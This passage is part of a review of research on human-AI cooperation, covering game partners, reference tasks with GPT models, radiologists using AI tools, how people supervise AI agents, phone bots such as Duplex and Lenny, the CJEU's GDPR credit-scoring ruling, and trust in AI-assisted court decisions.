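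In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) had 94 students each play two games with another student, two with a program whose rules came from human play, and two with a program that had learned by playing with the rule-based one. Students rated how cooperative each partner seemed on a six-point scale, and the averages were 4.1 for the other student, 3.7 for the rule-based program and 2.4 for the learned one. Their sense of being a team was not significantly stronger with another student than with the rule-based program.

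A machine can apparently come close to a human partner in this game if it plays in a way people recognise. The evidence has two weaknesses. Just before rating their partner, students learned whether it was a person or a machine, so their opinions of machines may have affected the ratings. Programs trained with a single partner also tend to play badly with others, so the learned program may have got low ratings for its mistakes rather than for being hard to understand. The students rated their own contribution about the same whichever partner they had.

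### A partner that takes notes on people's habits

A machine might also cooperate better if it had a better picture of the person. *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a video-game kitchen where a person and an agent made burgers together. The agent ran on GPT-4o mini, a small language model that is now well outdated. One version of the agent regularly wrote itself notes on the person's habits, such as starting with the most urgent order, and on how to adapt to them. The other took no notes. Each of the 68 participants played three games with each version. Some pairs could send messages both ways, some only one way, and some not at all.

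The notes had helped when the agent played with a simple program, raising its average score from 115.5 to 136. When the agent played with people, the notes made no significant difference to the score. Among pairs without messages, each person's best game averaged 181 points with the notes and 177 without them. People still felt that the agent with notes understood them better and that they understood it slightly better.

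Messages didn't help either. Pairs in which both partners could send messages had the lowest scores, averaging about 164. Most people sent fewer than one message per game, since they had to stop cooking to click on one of 11 prepared messages. They said they mostly worked out the agent's intentions from its actions. The groups had only 16 to 18 people each, and prepared messages such as "we need bread" are poorly suited to clearing up misunderstandings. Still, the results suggest that partners who can see each other working may have less need to talk.

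A later paper, *DPMT* (2025), also found that people gave higher ratings to an agent that modelled its partner than to three other agents. The games in that study lasted only 90 seconds.

### Describing pictures to a person or a language model

Psychologists have long studied common ground by having one person describe unfamiliar shapes for another to pick out. Two research groups repeated this task with both human pairs and language models, which gives the most direct comparison between human and machine partners.

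In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026), 109 students took turns with a partner describing ten figures made of geometric pieces. The partner was either another student or GPT-5, and the students were not told which. Each pair went through all ten figures five times, and after each turn both partners saw whether the right figure had been chosen.

| Pair | Correct at first | Correct by the end | Words per description by the end |
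|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 6 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | about 30 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 56 |

People mostly compared the figures to familiar things, such as an ice skater, and soon needed only a few words. GPT-5 tended to list shapes and their positions. Two copies of GPT-5 started out much worse than two people but ended up slightly better, so the model could learn to coordinate, but in a way that worked badly with people.

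Style might have explained the difference, so in a second experiment the researchers told GPT-5 to use analogies and shorten its descriptions over time. Its conversations with people became about as brief as those between two people, and 59% of its partners thought it was human. Accuracy improved but stayed well below that of human pairs. Jones and colleagues conclude that partners also need similar ways of interpreting what they see. This fits the simulation theory of folk psychology. Someone who says "ice skater" can count on another person to see roughly the same resemblance, but a model may not see it.

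In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) had one partner describe 12 baskets so that the other could put them in the right order. Each pair did this four times and could chat freely, so partners could ask questions and correct each other. Pairs of people raised their accuracy from 80% to over 90% while using fewer words. When GPT-5.2 described the baskets to a person, accuracy started at 85% and then fell by about 15 percentage points a round. The model kept adding new details to descriptions that had already worked, and sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order. Some people asked it to clarify at first and then gave up. When people described the baskets and GPT-5.2 placed them, accuracy started lower than in any other kind of pair and did not improve, even though these pairs wrote far more.

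People rated human partners above 4 out of 5 for capability, helpfulness and adaptability, and GPT-5.2 below 3. In this experiment, at least, people also did better with the partner they felt better about.

GPT-5.2 may have failed partly because it lost track of the list, which has little to do with common ground. The researchers had turned off its extra reasoning so that it would reply quickly. With reasoning off, accuracy between two copies of the model fell from 92% to 77%. In a few trials with reasoning on, it stayed between 83% and 100%. These results only suggest an explanation, since the trials with reasoning on did not include people and there were at most two for each setting. OpenAI has also released stronger models since then, so the size of the gap is probably out of date.

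*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) had 40 people solve puzzles with GPT-4.1, an older model. The study had no human-human pairs, but its conversations show how attempts to fix misunderstandings can fail. One partner saw the finished pattern and told the other which four of 24 pieces to use and where to put them. Pairs solved more puzzles when the partner giving instructions could see the other's progress. They did not get significantly better over four puzzles, even though the same pieces reappeared.

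In one conversation, a person told the model to rotate a piece and then had to repeat the correction in the next puzzle. Ana, by contrast, kept giving directions from Ben's point of view after the wardrobe jammed once. In another conversation, the person asked "is that right?" and the model replied that it could not see the person's progress, then went on to the next piece. People adapted to the model, though. Some began using piece numbers the model had introduced, such as "ID16", which suited the software but gave them more to remember.

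Training might help with some of this. Zeng and colleagues report in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) that training got models to shorten their messages by up to 26% as a game went on. But the second experiment by Jones and colleagues suggests that shorter messages would not be enough.

In these picture games, better understanding goes with better results almost by definition, because a correct choice is evidence that one partner understood the other's description. In the kitchen, people could watch an agent they understood less, work around it, and still do well. Shared understanding therefore probably improves results most when partners depend on each other's words or signals and can't easily see what the other is doing. Elsewhere, it may mainly make the work more pleasant, which could still affect whether people want to keep working with a machine.

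### Teamwork that these experiments did not test

None of these experiments compared a human partner with a machine partner while also varying the explanations. Paleja and colleagues varied what the robot explained but had no human partner. Jones and Zeng and their colleagues compared people with models but did not test explanations of how the models worked. So it is still unknown whether a good explanation would bring a machine partner closer to a human one. Even one sentence telling people that GPT-5 describes figures by their geometry might have helped.

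The partnerships were also short. Siu and colleagues' sessions lasted at most two and a half hours, and Attig and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study long-term partnerships. Over months, a machine that keeps notes between sessions could learn people's habits, but its behaviour may change when its developer updates it.

Partners in these games shared a goal by design. Attig and colleagues point out that Hanabi leaves players little room to put their own goals first, so it can't show whether a partner would stay committed when something else was more attractive.

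Researchers have begun to study more open-ended work. In *Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration* (2025), people made advertisements with an agent that could do everything they could except submit the finished ads. *Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming* (2026) compared pairs of people who shared an AI programming assistant to people who worked alone with one. It had no pairs working without AI, so it can show what a second person adds to work with an AI, but not how an AI compares with a human programming partner.

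## Explanations in workplaces and in decisions about individuals

People at work may use the same system for years alongside their other tasks, and their mistakes can hurt someone. Researchers who watch them can notice habits that would not appear in a one-hour experiment, but often can't tell whether the resulting decisions were right.

### Radiologists and advice without reasons

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina spent more than 500 hours over ten months from January 2019 observing 40 radiologists at an American teaching hospital for *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022). Three departments used neural networks, one to find lung cancer, another to find breast cancer, and the third to judge the maturity of children's bones. The doctors first formed their own opinion and then looked at the software's, which disagreed with theirs in most cases. The software gave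 no reasons for its results, and the cancer tools only marked places on the scan. One doctor could not see why the software had picked out some specks of calcium and ignored others that looked identical.

The lung specialists investigated the disagreements by zooming in on each marked spot, changing the contrast, comparing older scans, and scrolling through neighbouring images to see whether the spot continued like a blood vessel or stopped abruptly like a nodule. One doctor found three marks he hadn't expected, rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. When the software failed one afternoon, another doctor put the case aside and pressed a technician for the results.

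The breast specialists mostly glanced at the marks and dismissed them. They saw over 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on each, and years of false alarms had convinced them that the marks weren't worth their time. The bone specialists wanted to understand their tool but had little information to work with. They estimated a child's bone age to the nearest year by comparing one X-ray of the hand with pictures in a textbook, while the software gave answers such as "11 years 8 months". One doctor estimated a boy's bone age at between 8 and 9, while the software's estimate was close to 10. She looked at the same X-ray and textbook again, found nothing new, and kept her estimate.

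Lebovitz and colleagues say that doctors usually settle disagreements with colleagues by questioning them and building on common ground, but that no common ground was possible with these tools as designed. The lung specialists could still use the software's advice well, without understanding the machine, because they could check the advice against the scan. They found out whether a spot was a nodule, but not why the software had marked it.

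An explanation might have helped the bone specialists more. Two of them argued about whether the software was using the wrist, because if it was, they would have disagreed with its result. A heat map could have shown them. Lebovitz and colleagues found that one was technically possible for this algorithm, but the hospital had not installed it.

The study can't show which department was right, because the researchers had no long-term data on the patients' health. The lung specialists may have become more accurate or only more confident. The departments also differed in time pressure, images and the usefulness of their tools, and three departments are too few to separate these causes.

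Medical software has changed a lot since 2019, but doctors still disagree about how to work with it. *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes an editorial in which Eric Topol and Pranav Rajpurkar argue that radiologists and AI systems should have clearly separate roles. Rajpurkar says that the field is "stuck between distrust and dependence". *Critical Engagement* (2025) argues instead for models whose reasoning doctors can follow, so that doctors can decide whether to change their minds and can improve their own practice. The lung specialists decided whether to change their minds without seeing the model's reasoning, but a doctor who knew why the software had marked a spot might also learn what to look for in the next patient.

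### Watching an agent work

Many AI agents used in office work display their steps as they go, which in principle lets people follow the work and intervene. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026), researchers from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto interviewed 12 engineers, designers and researchers at a large technology company about what they did while an agent was running.

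Ten of the 12 participants said they often watched to catch errors or wrong assumptions, and one had stopped an agent that was looking in the wrong folder. But they mostly found the accounts unreadable, and watching often felt like a waste of time. Eleven said they switched to other work while they waited, and seven mentioned their phones or social media. These groups overlap, so the same person might watch one run and leave the next. One participant said, "I basically trust it," but had no technical background and could not judge what the agent was doing.

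Pu and colleagues then built a second chat window that analyzed the agent's work and pointed out decisions it had made without being asked. Sixteen people tried it while making a web application or a video. They felt more involved and noticed choices they had forgotten to specify, which they would otherwise have found only in the finished product. Using the second window also took effort, especially when its suggestions got too far ahead of the agent's work. Unlike the full account of the agent's steps, it directed people to the points where they and the agent might understand the task differently, which is where partners need to repair their shared understanding.

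In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 40.2% of the software practitioners surveyed said they let agents run with little active monitoring. One interviewee thought that following an agent too closely turned a user into "more of a maintainer of AI". According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most work on overseeing AI has consisted of conceptual arguments or controlled studies of mostly artificial tasks, and researchers are only beginning to find out what users do in real settings.

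In interviews, people can describe the errors they caught but not the ones they never noticed. Pu and colleagues asked about specific recent waits instead of typical behaviour, which makes the answers less dependent on people's theories about themselves but still doesn't reveal unnoticed errors. Their sample of 12 people from one company also can't show how common any habit is elsewhere.

Tests in which researchers know the right result fill part of the gap. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), 12 people supervised an agent that operated a computer for them. Excluding attempts that timed out or broke down, the people and agent together got one of nine attempts wrong on the first task, five of ten on the second, and ten of twelve on the third, although three of those ten wrong answers were reasonable but incomplete. Eight participants said they would like to do other things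 while the agent worked, which would leave them even less chance to notice mistakes.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) observed 36 people checking an agent's code. They ran tests and inspected the results, but often didn't run the one check that would have exposed a hidden defect, and sometimes misread the evidence they had. The share of defects they found varied greatly between tasks, while their confidence stayed about the same. So they were making an effort and paying attention, but they didn't know where this agent was likely to go wrong, which colleagues gradually learn about each other.

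A much larger study, *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), gives a more hopeful picture of people's effort. It analysed 249,834 real conversations with AI systems and found that people engaged more actively with the output as the stakes rose. Conversations about high-stakes tasks were nearly twice as long as those about trivial ones. This fits the argument by Vasconcelos and colleagues that people check more when they have more to gain from it. The figures are based on what people did, not what they remembered doing. But a long conversation may mean that someone examined an answer carefully, or that the person and the AI system kept misunderstanding each other.

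### Callers who may be machines

Someone who supervises an AI agent knows that it is a machine, but people who talk to one on the telephone may not. At a conference in 2018, Google played a recording of its Duplex system booking a haircut. The woman at the salon gave no sign that she found the caller odd. When she asked for a moment to look something up, Duplex replied "mhm", and the audience of software developers laughed loudly at a sound that nobody would normally notice. As far as the woman could tell, she and the caller had understood each other well enough to agree on an appointment.

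After Google released the service, people online searched a recording of a restaurant booking for signs that the caller was artificial. One pointed to a pause of a second and a half, and another thought the caller had got to the point too quickly. The caller was human, because Google also used people to make some of the calls. Both clues were real features of the conversation, but only someone who already suspected a machine would have treated them as evidence.

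A much cruder program called Lenny wastes telemarketers' time without understanding anything they say. It plays 16 recordings of a rambling old man, one each time the caller falls silent, and repeats the last 12 until the caller hangs up. Merve Sahin and colleagues studied 200 of these calls in 2017 and found that they lasted ten minutes on average. Callers explicitly said that they were talking to an automated system in only 5% of them. Others may have realised this but hung up without saying so, and telemarketers have a reason to persist because they are paid to sell.

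The recordings show how the callers made sense of Lenny. He said early on that he could barely hear, so they repeated themselves. One saleswoman asked to speak to another member of the family, took the recording's "yes, yes, yes" as an answer, and continued. When the stories began to repeat, some callers decided that he was senile, which explained his behaviour and let them go on treating him as a person. Once callers realised that Lenny was a recording, the sales pitch no longer made sense, though one man spent another 20 minutes testing what Lenny would say.

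People did the same before there were chatbots. In an experiment published in 1967, the sociologist Harold Garfinkel had ten students ask a supposed counsellor yes-or-no questions about a personal problem. The answers came from a table of random numbers, but the students usually found them meaningful because they took them as replies from someone trained to give advice. A smooth conversation is therefore weak evidence that people understand a machine. They may be supplying the reasons themselves, based on what they believe about the speaker, as in Ivarsson's example of the police officer and the con artist.

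### A refused phone contract

An applicant refused by an automated system can't keep the conversation going as the telemarketers did. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known in the proceedings as CK. It relied on an automated assessment of her creditworthiness by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good.

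The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had not given CK this information and had not adequately explained why it couldn't. The judgment was final, but CK still had no explanation because it was unclear what the company had to do to comply. She took the matter to the Administrative Court in Vienna. According to CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking and financial law, that court thought she should receive at least the data used, the mathematical formula behind the score, and the values the company had put into it.

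The Vienna court sent its questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) in February 2022, and the CJEU gave its judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), on 27 February 2025. According to the CJEU's summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. Sending her an algorithm is not enough, because that would be neither concise nor intelligible. It may be appropriate to tell her how much the result would have changed with different data.

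This last suggestion is a counterfactual explanation of the kind Wachter and colleagues proposed, but the duty the Court describes goes further. Paragraph 66 of the judgment, which datenschutz notizen quotes, again refers to the principles "actually applied". In explainable AI terms, the explanation has to be faithful as well as readable, so a bank or credit agency could not meet the duty with a sensible justification unrelated to how it reached the score.

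Suppose Dun & Bradstreet had told CK that it used her age, her address and her payment record, that a short time at her address had counted against her, and that two more years there would have been enough. If she had in fact lived there for five years, she could point out the mistake. If the data were right, she could argue that a recent move does little to predict whether someone will pay €10 a month. She still couldn't predict how the system would score her neighbour, but the judgment doesn't require that. The law requires enough understanding to judge the reasons for one decision and to challenge it. She would need a person to argue with to reach anything like shared understanding, and the explanation is meant to make that argument possible.

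She also has to take the company's word for what procedure it applied, which is awkward in a case where the score and the refusal didn't seem to match. Part of the Court's answer is that a company which says the information contains trade secrets must show it to a regulator or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. National law is not allowed to impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets. A judge or regulator can therefore compare an explanation with the real procedure, which a refused applicant cannot do.

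That comparison should be manageable for a score built from a formula with a few factors, as the Vienna court seems to have assumed, but it would be much harder for a large neural network. A company could offer LIME's weighted sum, but this simplified imitation of the network probably does not describe the principles the network applied. More cases are likely to test the limits of the rules on automated decisions. MLex, a news service on regulation, reports that a dispute between an Austrian consumer group and an online retailer that scores its customers' credit risk has also gone to the EU's highest court.

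### Trust in an unfavourable ruling

The EU judges want explanations to help people challenge decisions, but explanations may also make people less inclined to do so. *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a ResponseSource press release from November 2026, describes a study by University College Dublin's Smurfit business school and Trinity College Dublin. The researchers asked 859 UK adults to imagine losing a court case decided with the help of AI. Some read how the AI worked, some read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation.

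| Average rating on a seven-point scale | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

These are large changes for a few sentences of text. Most of the effect on trust seems to have come from feeling respected, which accounted for 61% to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust. People reasonably care about respect. A court that makes the effort to explain itself treats the parties better than one that doesn't, even if they can't follow the explanation.

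Participants may have felt respected without understanding the AI. The reported results include no test of whether they could say what the AI had done, predict its recommendation in a similar case, or recognise a mistake in it. Even a false explanation could increase someone's trust in the process if it was polite and sounded reasonable. Participants also only imagined losing, and someone who had really lost a home or custody of a child might read the same paragraph very differently.

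Whether the fall in the intention to appeal is good depends on whether the ruling was sound. An explanation that persuades the loser to accept a sound ruling spares everyone a pointless appeal, but if the ruling rested on a mistake, the loser may have given up a case they should have won. Researchers could test whether explanations help people tell the difference by putting an error into half of the rulings. If explanations gave people understanding, they should make appeals less common when the ruling was sound and more common when it was wrong. If appeals fell equally in both groups, the explanations would have increased trust without helping people judge whether the court deserved it.
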